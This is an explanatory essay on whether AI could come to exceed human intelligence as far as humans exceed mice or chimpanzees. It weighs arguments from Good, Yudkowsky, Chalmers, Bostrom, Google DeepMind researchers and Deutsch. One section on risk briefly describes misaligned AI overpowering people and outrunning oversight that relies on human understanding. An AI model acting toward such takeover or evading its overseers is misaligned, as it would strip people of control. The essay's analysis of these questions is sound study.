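# Could artificial intelligence come to exceed human intelligence as far as humans exceed animals?

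## The claim and what it means

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed humans on virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the writers who think people could build one say it could exceed human intelligence by as much as human intelligence exceeds a chimpanzee's, or even a mouse's. Several of them expect such a system within decades. Critics reject the comparison for very different reasons. The claim has also taken several forms since the 1960s, which adds to the difficulty of assessing it.

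### The claim from 1965 to 2010

The usual starting point is the statistician I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

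Good did not quantify "far" or mention animals in his definition. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. If so, the gap between an ordinary person and something beyond every genius is small, at least in terms of engineering effort.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, later illustrated that short stretch in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life, he wrote, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" at the bottom to Einstein at the top. He replaced it with a longer line, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all crowd together near the left end and the line continues to the right. His reason was that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and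 a cerebellum, and differ at most by what he called engine tweaks. He added that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart.

The picture implies that an AI would pass quickly from average human intelligence to Einstein's. Scott Alexander (2017) illustrated this with invented dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. An AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander then came to doubt the picture and proposed an alternative, an imaginary "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the distance from mouse to Einstein then lies within the human range, and a project that took five years to match a chimpanzee might need another fifty to pass Einstein.

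Which picture is right depends on what the line measures. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Commenters raised the same point when the post appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias. One of them, Anna Salamon, distinguished the design effort a mind requires from how much it can accomplish. The chimpanzee is much further from any human than two humans are from each other in design effort, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve, but the comparison is less obvious for accomplishment. Yudkowsky granted that these were different scales, though he doubted that they would diverge much. He also replied that accomplishments depend too heavily on circumstance, since Einstein would look less intelligent on such a scale if he were shut in an asylum, even though he would be the same man.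 Another commenter noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The remark was meant as support, but it weakens the anatomical argument, because a list of shared parts puts the mouse next to Einstein as well.

The diagram is a sound warning against mistaking the range of human ability for the whole scale. But it is not a measurement, and Yudkowsky admitted that the examples he placed towards the right came from science fiction.

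The philosopher David Chalmers gave the claim its most exact form in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that each level would lead to the next. The definitions assume, as he noted, that intelligence exists and can be compared between very different systems. He did not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence, and he judged intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a machine could qualify as AI++ whether or not it was conscious.

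### AGI, superintelligence and effective compute

Good and Chalmers both measured the machine against a single very clever person. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) raise the standard to a large organisation. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because current models already exceed people in many respects without being general enough to count as AGI. Some writers instead use the term for a system that can do most economically valuable work, and others for one that can match domain experts at almost any remote job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI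 will arrive to such differences in definition.

Superintelligence, or ASI, has a loose sense and a strict one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the loose sense, defining it as a system whose cognitive abilities surpass those of human beings in virtually all domains. A machine that was only slightly better than the best person in every field would meet this definition. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter one, under which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and must do so across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. That is hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour, about what an entire research field or a large corporation could supply. The machine should also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, so their definition includes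 speed, which Chalmers set aside. Systems that excel in one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not qualify.

The experts in this thought experiment have only the technology and learning of 2010. The date is fixed because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and giving it the task. Ten years with 2010 equipment would not be enough for that. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system is superintelligent once it does equally well with or without a large group of human helpers. They set it aside, partly because it could set a much higher standard.

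The size of the human team also connects this definition with the animal comparison. No number of mice, however well coordinated, could do in ten years what one person does at a desk in an afternoon. If machines exceeded people by that much, adding more people would not close the gap, and the DeepMind definition tests for this by comparing machines with a large team.

Effective compute, the remaining term, is the amount of computation available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles even though nobody has bought a chip. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors:

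- computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times;
- investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times;
- algorithmic efficiency grows about 3 times.

The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion (10<sup>10</sup>) in a decade. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound along with the growth. Effective compute is also only an input, so ten billion times as much of it need not yield ten billion times as much intelligence. They leave open whether abilities would grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between.

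### Three questions that people run together

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) describes the view he opposes as holding that self-improving machines will "quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". "Orders of magnitude" (each one a factor of ten) refers to the size of the gap, and "quickly" refers to when it would open. Comparisons with mice and chimpanzees usually also imply that people would be unable to follow what the machines were doing or to resist them. The claim therefore raises three questions: whether such a gap is possible, whether it could open within a few decades, and whether it would be like the gap between humans and other animals.

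Chalmers argued for AI++ but allowed that even human-level AI might take centuries to arrive. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Others who took superintelligence just as seriously had predicted much earlier dates. By Chalmers's account, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, in a 1996 essay he later marked obsolete, predicted a singularity by 2021. These failed predictions are evidence about how well people forecast superintelligence, not about whether it is possible.

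Even if a large gap opened soon, it need not resemble the one between people and animals. Genewein and colleagues consider a future where individual AI systems level off near human ability while effective compute keeps growing. Operators could then run millions of human-level systems, divide hard problems among them and coordinate the work as companies and markets do. The organisation as a whole might reach superintelligence even though no member was a "vastly super-human genius". A person could presumably understand any single memo passed between two members, even if nobody could read them all, whereas a mouse cannot understand any part of what a human organisation does.

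Understanding a machine is also different from being able to resist it. Shanahan (2012) starts from Wittgenstein's lion, which people could not understand even if it spoke, because it inhabits a different world from theirs. He supposes that an AI+ would be more inscrutable still. But a lion is no cleverer than a person, so failing to understand another mind is poor evidence that it is more intelligent. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) hold that an AI would not need to be superintelligent to cause human extinction. If they are right, people could lose control to a machine whose reasoning they could still follow.

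### Why the answer matters for risk

Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, not the reverse. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post that goes on to question the analogy with AI, says the analogy is so compelling because humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on Earth. If intelligence gave humans that control, machines with a similar lead over humans might come to take it.

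*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes AI takeover as one form of the danger, in which advanced AI is misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with humanity's, and is strong enough to overpower people. The paper also lists takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence. The size of the AI's lead over human intelligence matters just as much in that case, even if the AI does exactly what its owners tell it, because the lead gives them an advantage over everyone else.

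The possible benefits also grow with the gap. Chalmers mentions a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, along with the danger of an end to the human race. Good tried to estimate the value of the first ultraintelligent machine. He started from an existing estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", though he noted that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

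The size and kind of the gap also affect which precautions could work. If machines exceeded people as far as people exceed mice, no inspector could judge a machine's plans by reading them, and any safeguard that relied on human understanding would have to take effect before machines got that far ahead. If the lead were smaller, or of the organisational kind that Genewein and colleagues describe, auditors, courts and competing systems could still provide some check.

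### The main views

Those who think the gap could be vast see nothing special about the human level of intelligence. Yudkowsky considers the brain poorly designed for science because it evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat. Digital systems can run faster than brains, hold more in working memory and copy themselves exactly, along with their experience. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least for collectives of systems.

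A second view holds that humans have already crossed the threshold that matters, which makes them different in kind from chimpanzees. Proponents attribute this difference to language, to cumulative culture (knowledge built up over generations) or to universality, the claim that a mind can in principle understand or compute anything that any other mind can, given enough time and memory. On this view, a machine could be faster and better informed than any person, but it would have no comparable threshold left to cross.

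Other sceptics accept that machines may become far more intelligent than people but doubt that this would give them much advantage. Intelligence cannot shorten the time a living body or an economy takes to respond to an experiment, nor can it remove the limits on the precision of measurements. Even Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, insist that it would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they mention the possibility that AGI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt.

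Some people also deny that minds differ along any single quantity. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the objection with two siblings, one better at composing music and the other at writing novels, where it makes little sense to ask which is smarter. They answer that if one sibling is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it is silly to insist that they are equally smart. That may be enough to rank two minds, but the claim that AI could be "as far above us as we are above mice" also depends on how far apart they are.

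## The case that the gap could become that large

Nobody has seen a mind as far beyond a person as a person is beyond a mouse, so the case that one could exist has to be indirect. There are reasons to think that human intelligence is low on the scale of possible minds. Many of the brain's physical limits do not apply to computers, and there is a possible route from machines of human ability to machines far above it.

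### The first species over the threshold

Humans are the only species on Earth to have built a technological civilisation, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out the case at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), concluded that they are far from the top of what a mind can be. He suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (reproduced on organism.earth). He thought they filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it.

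Evolution raises intelligence over millions of years, whereas people went from the first farms to computers in roughly ten thousand. A species that becomes just intelligent enough for science will therefore be doing science long before evolution has had time to make it much more intelligent. Similarly, the first aeroplanes were only slightly better than the machines that had failed to fly, and nobody thought they were the best aircraft possible.

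If this is right, humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation. The maximum possible intelligence could in principle be close to that minimum. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who doubted that AI++ was possible, granted that it would be surprising if the two coincided. Chalmers replied that it would be just as surprising if they were close, because the space of possible computations is vast and evolution's path through it was not directed at intelligence. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. The threshold argument also assumes that other species were held back by a lack of intelligence. If they mainly lacked language or culture, the fact that humans were first is weaker evidence about how much more intelligent a mind could be.

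In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky considers how much people do with the brains they have. He supposes that an important insight takes no more than five minutes, so someone awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, far more than even Einstein had. He also points out that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without pencil and paper, even though their brains have trillions of synapses. The multiplication example is better evidence because cheap calculators show that the task is easy. Nobody has shown that any mind could have insights back to back, and most of the time between them may be spent on the work that makes the next one possible.

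In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why the obstacles to making machines smarter should fall close to the human range. They agree that there will be bottlenecks and plateaus, and that more hardware will not always produce a smarter machine. But they note that human intelligence has many limitations too, and people still reached the Moon.

### The brain's physical limits

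Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit" because the brain has specific constraints. Its roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion to a thousand trillion connections must all fit inside a skull, and it runs on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at a few hundred metres a second at best. It also tires after hours, deteriorates after decades, and has to contain its own repair mechanisms.

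Many of these limits don't apply to computers. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and its owners can add memory or replace a worn part. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or roughly 125 megabytes, which is about a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone holds.

The brain is also slow to act on what it takes in. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), a neuroscience paper, estimates that the senses gather about a billion bits of information a second, but that a person's behaviour as a whole conveys only about ten. The paper presents this difference as unexplained, along with why the brain needs billions of neurons to process ten bits a second and why people can think about only one thing at a time. Part of the explanation may be that the brain discards what it does not need, in which case a machine that could process far more bits a second would gain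 less than the figures suggest. But a machine that could write out a whole design as quickly as it thought of it would clearly have an advantage over a person typing.

By a common estimate, the brain does about 35 times as much computation per watt as an H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI. The brain performs the equivalent of about a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second on about 20 watts, while the chip needs 700 watts to do roughly the same. But a company can build a larger machine by buying more chips and electricity, whereas a brain cannot draw more power.

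Carlsmith supports the argument by observing that cognitive ability already varies a great deal among people and between species, which suggests that it could vary further, and that machines have already matched or exceeded people at particular tasks such as calculation and game-playing. Neither observation is enough to estimate how much ability a given change in hardware would add. A brain with twice as many neurons would probably be better at something, but we can't tell from the constraints alone what it would be better at, or by how much.

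### How much faster a machine could think

Part of the case is that computers could work much faster than brains. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, reports Bostrom as saying that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second and sends signals at about 120 metres a second. A processor running at two billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than that firing rate, and light travels two and a half million times faster than those signals.

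Even a tiny fraction of that would matter. A machine that thought exactly as a capable person does, but a hundred times faster, would do a century of thinking in a year. If it asked a person a question and waited ten minutes for the answer, it would have the equivalent of nearly seventeen hours to think about something else.

Bostrom's own examples go much further. They involve an emulation, a working copy of a human brain that runs on a computer. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation a million times faster than the original does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. At ten thousand times the normal speed, it could watch a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours, although a one-metre fall would actually seem to last about an hour and a quarter. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How smart could a superintelligence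 get?* that the laws of physics allow geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions or billions.

Physics may allow it, but a comparison of clock speeds does not show that AI systems think at anything like that rate. A processor cycle is only the tick of a clock, and any useful piece of thinking takes a great many ticks. A forum post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, works through the delays on the A100, an older Nvidia chip that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second:

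- reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next level 200 to 350;
- multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), the basic operation in a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently;
- a large model performs about 200 of these multiplications, one after another, for each token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.

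Two hundred steps of 100 microseconds take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce about 50 tokens a second in sequence. A neuron firing at its maximum rate could fire four times in those 20 milliseconds. The chip completes 200 successive steps in the same time, which makes it fifty times faster than the neuron instead of ten million. In the discussion below the post, its author reaches a similar figure by comparing the model's output with human typing. Fifty tokens a second is perhaps twenty words, and a person typing quickly manages about one word a second. On that estimate, a system would need to be only five times as fast as the one in the example to be a hundred times faster than people.

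These figures describe ordinary chips that many users share, and faster designs are possible. An engineer who works on such chips replied that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in the model could run about a million times faster than the brain. He calculated that a machine for a model the size of GPT-3.5, an early version of the system behind ChatGPT, would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as a single H100. The post's author objected that signals would take too long to cross so large a chip, and the engineer answered that designers would divide it into thousands of small ones with optical links. He also saw no reason to build it at the time, because a model of that period would go badly wrong within minutes and running it faster would only make it fail sooner. Speed-ups in the tens are therefore much better supported than speed-ups in the millions, which depend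 on hardware that has been calculated but not built.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Speed is only one of three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on his book, summarises them:

- a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster;
- a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and it improves as their number grows or their organisation gets better;
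- a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

The post compares the ways a mind could improve with the ways a baker could, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Minds that were only faster or more numerous would be hard to compete with, but the claim about mice and chimpanzees seems to require better thinking, since more time would not enable a mouse to do algebra.

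The main objection to relying on speed is that running a mind faster does not let it solve problems it could never solve at its normal speed. A dog's mind running a thousand times faster would still not work out calculus, because a dog could not do that in any amount of time. More dogs would not help either. Chalmers accepts the general point and does not count speed alone as intelligence.

He nevertheless thinks that enough speed could produce something very close to AI++. In his reply to critics, he imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He says the distance between that being and a person is at least the distance between a person and a dog, if not that between a person and a mouse. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so even a team of hundreds would have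 to think 158 million times faster than people do, which is well beyond the misleading ten-million ratio of clock speeds. The original project also had to build factories and produce its materials, which nobody can do in a second by thinking. The example illustrates how far speed might go in principle, but it is not a guide to what anyone could build.

A better reply to the dog objection is that people, unlike dogs, can already do mathematics and design computers, so extra speed would let them get further in such work. Bostrom makes this more exact by distinguishing a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do as it stands, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after first building a better mind. The three forms differ in direct reach, but Bostrom holds that they have the same indirect reach. A fast enough copy of a good engineer might spend a thousand subjective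 years designing a mind of higher quality, and a large organisation of such copies might do the same, but a fast dog could not. For people, the question is then whether a better kind of mind exists and whether someone of human ability could find it, given enough time.

Adding people is a weaker substitute for faster thinking than it first appears. In the reading-group post's example, a person who works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups do well when they can split a task into independent parts, but they lose time to communication and cannot speed up reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. A single fast mind can usually do whatever the group can, because it can work through the parts in turn.

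It is also uncertain how much more a group achieves as it grows. In the discussion below the post, one commenter claimed that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that extra scientists now add almost nothing. He had not published the data. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one, who worked on graphene, said each of his experiments had been much harder than the last. If the commenter was right, better organisation could free up a great deal of ability that science now wastes, and copies of one mind might be easier to organise. But if the easy discoveries have run out, larger collectives will also find further advances harder to make, just as larger universities do.

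Quality is the form closest to the animal comparison and the hardest to describe. Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental capacity with people who lack it. As the reading-group post notes, it is far from obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean. In one of Bostrom's examples, people recognise a face without effort because a large part of the brain is specialised for vision, but they have to work through a computer program or a chemical pathway with slow general reasoning. A machine could have something like a visual system for programs or chemistry, and see at a glance what a specialist takes a week to work out.

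### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

Much of the older literature was about brain emulations or hypothetical machines. The more recent *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, lists six advantages of digital systems, several of which current AI models already have. Genewein and colleagues chose properties that improve with more computation in ways that biological intelligence cannot match. Most of the six fit one of Bostrom's three forms better than the others, though the paper does not sort them that way.

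| Advantage | What it allows | Form it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current language models can take in several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | More computation can make each line of thought run faster, or run many lines at once | Speed, and collective where the work runs in parallel |
| Working memory and memorisation | A system can keep far more in view than a person, and can memorise large parts of the internet | Quality |
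| Moving between machines | A system can transfer to a faster or more efficient computer, or spread across several | All three, indirectly |
| Exact copying | An operator can duplicate a system along with everything it has learned, and can pause, restore or delete the copies | Collective |
| Shared learning | Copies can pass on experience directly, including the adjustments that training makes to their internal settings | Collective, and to some extent quality |

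Exact copying is probably the AI advantage with the least human equivalent. Raising and training a surgeon takes more than twenty years, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. An operator who has trained one capable system can run as many copies as the hardware allows, all with the same skills from the first day. If each copy works on a different problem and shares what it learns, every copy can gain more experience in a week than a person gains in a lifetime. Genewein and colleagues expect that a culture of such systems could eventually develop much faster than human culture, which is limited to what people can pass on through speech and writing. They caution that shared experience has limits, because a recording of someone else's decisions can leave out the information about cause and effect that a learner needs.

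The right-hand column is mostly about speed and numbers. Working memory is the only item that bears directly on quality, and it could matter a good deal. People can keep only a few things in mind, so they have to break a long proof into pieces and trust that the pieces fit together. A system that could keep the whole proof in mind might notice connections that they would miss. But larger memory is not obviously the main difference between a person and a chimpanzee. The list strongly supports the claim that machines could outperform large human organisations, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they would have thoughts no person could follow.

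Digital systems also have disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and that digital machines have to convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world. They also discuss the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that the narrowness of human communication is partly a benefit. Because people can say so little in a given time, they have to form deep models of the world and of each other, and compress what they know into abstractions. A machine that can exchange everything it knows may never need to do this, and so may never learn how. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data do seem able to understand and reason with human abstractions, but they think it is unclear whether that is enough.

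### From human level to far above it

The arguments so far concern what kinds of mind could exist. Chalmers also tried to show that somebody would build one. His argument moves up his three levels, from the average human (AI) to beyond any human (AI+) and on to the mouse comparison (AI++). In outline it runs:

1. There will be AI, before long and absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after and absent defeaters.
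3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after and absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long and absent defeaters.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but chooses decades to be cautious. "Before too long" is the sum of the separate periods, so the conclusion allows several centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban on research or a lack of interest. He keeps the term narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevented AI++.

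Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Bostrom and Carl Shulman pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a vast number, anyone asking how easily it evolves would be living on such a planet, so its evolution on Earth does not show that it is easy. Because of this objection, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

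The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve. He observes that having children is not one, since better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation is doubtful because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning, in which a program improves by training on examples or experience, is a much better candidate. If a learning algorithm reaches human-level ability with a certain amount of training, a slightly better algorithm with more training should get a little further.

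The third premise requires by far the largest increase in intelligence. Chalmers supports it with Good's intelligence explosion, which he sets out as a sequence. The first system to exceed its human creators, AI<sub>1</sub>, builds AI<sub>2</sub>, which exceeds AI<sub>1</sub> by at least the same ratio, and so on. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 steps are enough. To fit within "decades", each step could take no more than a year or two. Chalmers expects the later steps to be quick because the systems doing the design work would run on hardware much faster than a brain. The sequence continues only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design successors, which he regards as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

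The figures of 10 per cent and a hundred times are placeholders, since nobody has a scale on which to measure them. Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can write a program that is a better programmer still. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as scientific reasoning. This version answers people who deny that intelligence is a single thing, but it would make the gap certain only in programming. The size of the gap in any other field would depend on how closely that field was connected to programming. Chalmers finds a connection with science more plausible than one with happiness.

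Someone could accept that far better minds are possible and still deny that people can reach them. Human ability might fall just short of what it takes to design the first AI+, or every path from minds like ours to better ones might lead through worse ones, as a climber on a low hill has to go down before going up a mountain. Chalmers thinks it would be an odd coincidence if people could create minds at their own level but no higher. He worries less about the second possibility, because designs can vary in so many ways that at least one upward path is likely to remain open, and because a designer who sees a promising region some way off can jump to it, which evolution cannot do.

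The coincidence is less odd for systems that learn mainly from what people have written, because the best teaching material might run out at the level of human ability. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems may overcome that limit fairly smoothly by training on data they generate themselves as they interact with simulations and the real world. They also cite results from 2026 that go beyond imitation, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, reported by OpenAI, and an AI system that found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. These results are in mathematics and computing, where a machine can often check its own answers and learn from the result. It is harder to see how a system would train itself past human level in fields where only people can judge what counts as a good answer.

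## The case that humans have already passed the decisive threshold

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, believes that a mind either can create explanations or cannot. Since people can, he thinks no further step like the one from animals to humans is possible. Bostrom and Chalmers, by contrast, both treat human intelligence as one point on a scale that extends far above it.

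### People as universal explainers

Deutsch set out this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and a forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes some of the main passages. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If our brains lack something that no extra speed or memory could supply, he thinks Rees is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch equates with believing in the gods of Greek myth.

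For Deutsch, explaining is more than predicting correctly. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create understanding. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that every thinker, human or machine, creates understanding by making guesses and criticising them. Someone who learns to light a fire by watching an elder has to guess what each action is for, because nobody can copy a long and unfamiliar procedure without knowing the purpose of its parts. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he contrasts this with a wolf that chases a rabbit through a wood it has never seen. The wolf avoids every tree, but Deutsch attributes this to the program in its genes, which would make the next wolf do the same. The wolf could not tell a story about the chase, and he regards storytelling as the same kind of activity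 as explaining.

Number systems illustrate what Deutsch means by "universal". A notation that needs a new sign for each larger unit eventually runs out of signs, whereas ten digits written in columns can express any whole number. A later notation may be shorter, but it can't express more whole numbers. Deutsch thinks human thought arose through a similar jump to universality and guesses that the first genuine AI will make the same jump. He is fairly tentative about this, allowing that there could be intermediate levels, though he knows of no plausible argument for them.

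If Deutsch is right, no mind can be superhuman in the sense that the animal comparison requires. He expects only more automation, with the existing kind of thinking done faster and with more working memory, and says artificial scientists would never use ideas that humans are "inherently incapable of understanding". A commenter quotes this passage from the book below *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, a 2022 blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström.

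The reply to Rees is the weakest part of the argument. Rees said only that human brains might be unable to explain the hidden parts of reality, not that nothing could. Quantum theory is not supernatural just because chimpanzees can't understand it, and the same would be true of a later theory that people couldn't understand. Deutsch does have a point about method, since people could excuse any mystery by appealing to truths that only a superior mind could grasp. That is a reason not to use such truths as explanations, but it is not evidence that none exist.

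Universality in this sense also doesn't guarantee that a mind will achieve much. Deutsch thinks human ancestors already had it when they made clothes and campfires, yet they hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that trained children never to depart from tradition. Whatever the cause, a prehistoric band and a modern university have the same potential on his account, although cumulative culture has made their capabilities very different. Two minds can therefore be equal by his standard even if one is helpless against the other.

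### What the Church–Turing thesis adds

Deutsch's confidence comes partly from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently worked out which calculations a person can do purely by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for a procedure of this kind:

- it consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
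- it produces the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes a mistake;
- a person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil;
- it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can carry out any procedure that a person can carry out by following exact instructions. The converse is easier to establish, because a Turing machine's program is itself a list of exact instructions that a sufficiently patient person can follow. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, and nearly every modern computer works on this principle. A person with unlimited time and paper could therefore carry out by hand any calculation that an ordinary computer performs,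 including every step that an AI system takes.

Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* derives human universality directly from the thesis. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he regards both the brain and current AI models as approximate Turing machines, whose design lets them learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

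Church and Turing claimed less than this. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that their thesis concerns people who work by rote, and that it ignores limits such as boredom, death and shortages of paper. It implies nothing about the limits of machines. A machine might have basic operations that no human clerk could imitate, and nobody knows whether physics permits one. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a separate principle that would cover machines too: a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The difference between the two claims matters little for present AI, which runs on ordinary digital chips.

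Deutsch's view of apes poses a more awkward problem for the argument from computation. In Patel's interview, he says that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, and he guesses that its smaller memory would suffice. If so, apes lack a human intellect because of their program, not their hardware, and the argument leaves open whether a better program exists. Deutsch would answer that people could run that program too. But people cannot wipe and reload their brains, as a commenter on the forum post observes, so some built-in way of thinking may constrain them permanently. If people needed rewiring to run the better program, they would be in much the same position as the ape.

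### The pen-and-paper argument

A less technical version of the argument is popular on internet forums. Its proponents say that a change in kind occurred somewhere between the honeybee and the human, bringing complex language, mathematics and abstraction, and that no comparable change lies ahead. In their view, concepts that nobody can fully grasp seem to be too large for human working memory, and people work around this limit with a pen, a notebook or a laptop. An AI might take a year to solve a problem that would take mathematicians centuries, but the mathematicians would eventually solve it too. Chimpanzees would never solve the problems that people solve unless they evolved, just as a dog that thought faster would still never work out calculus.

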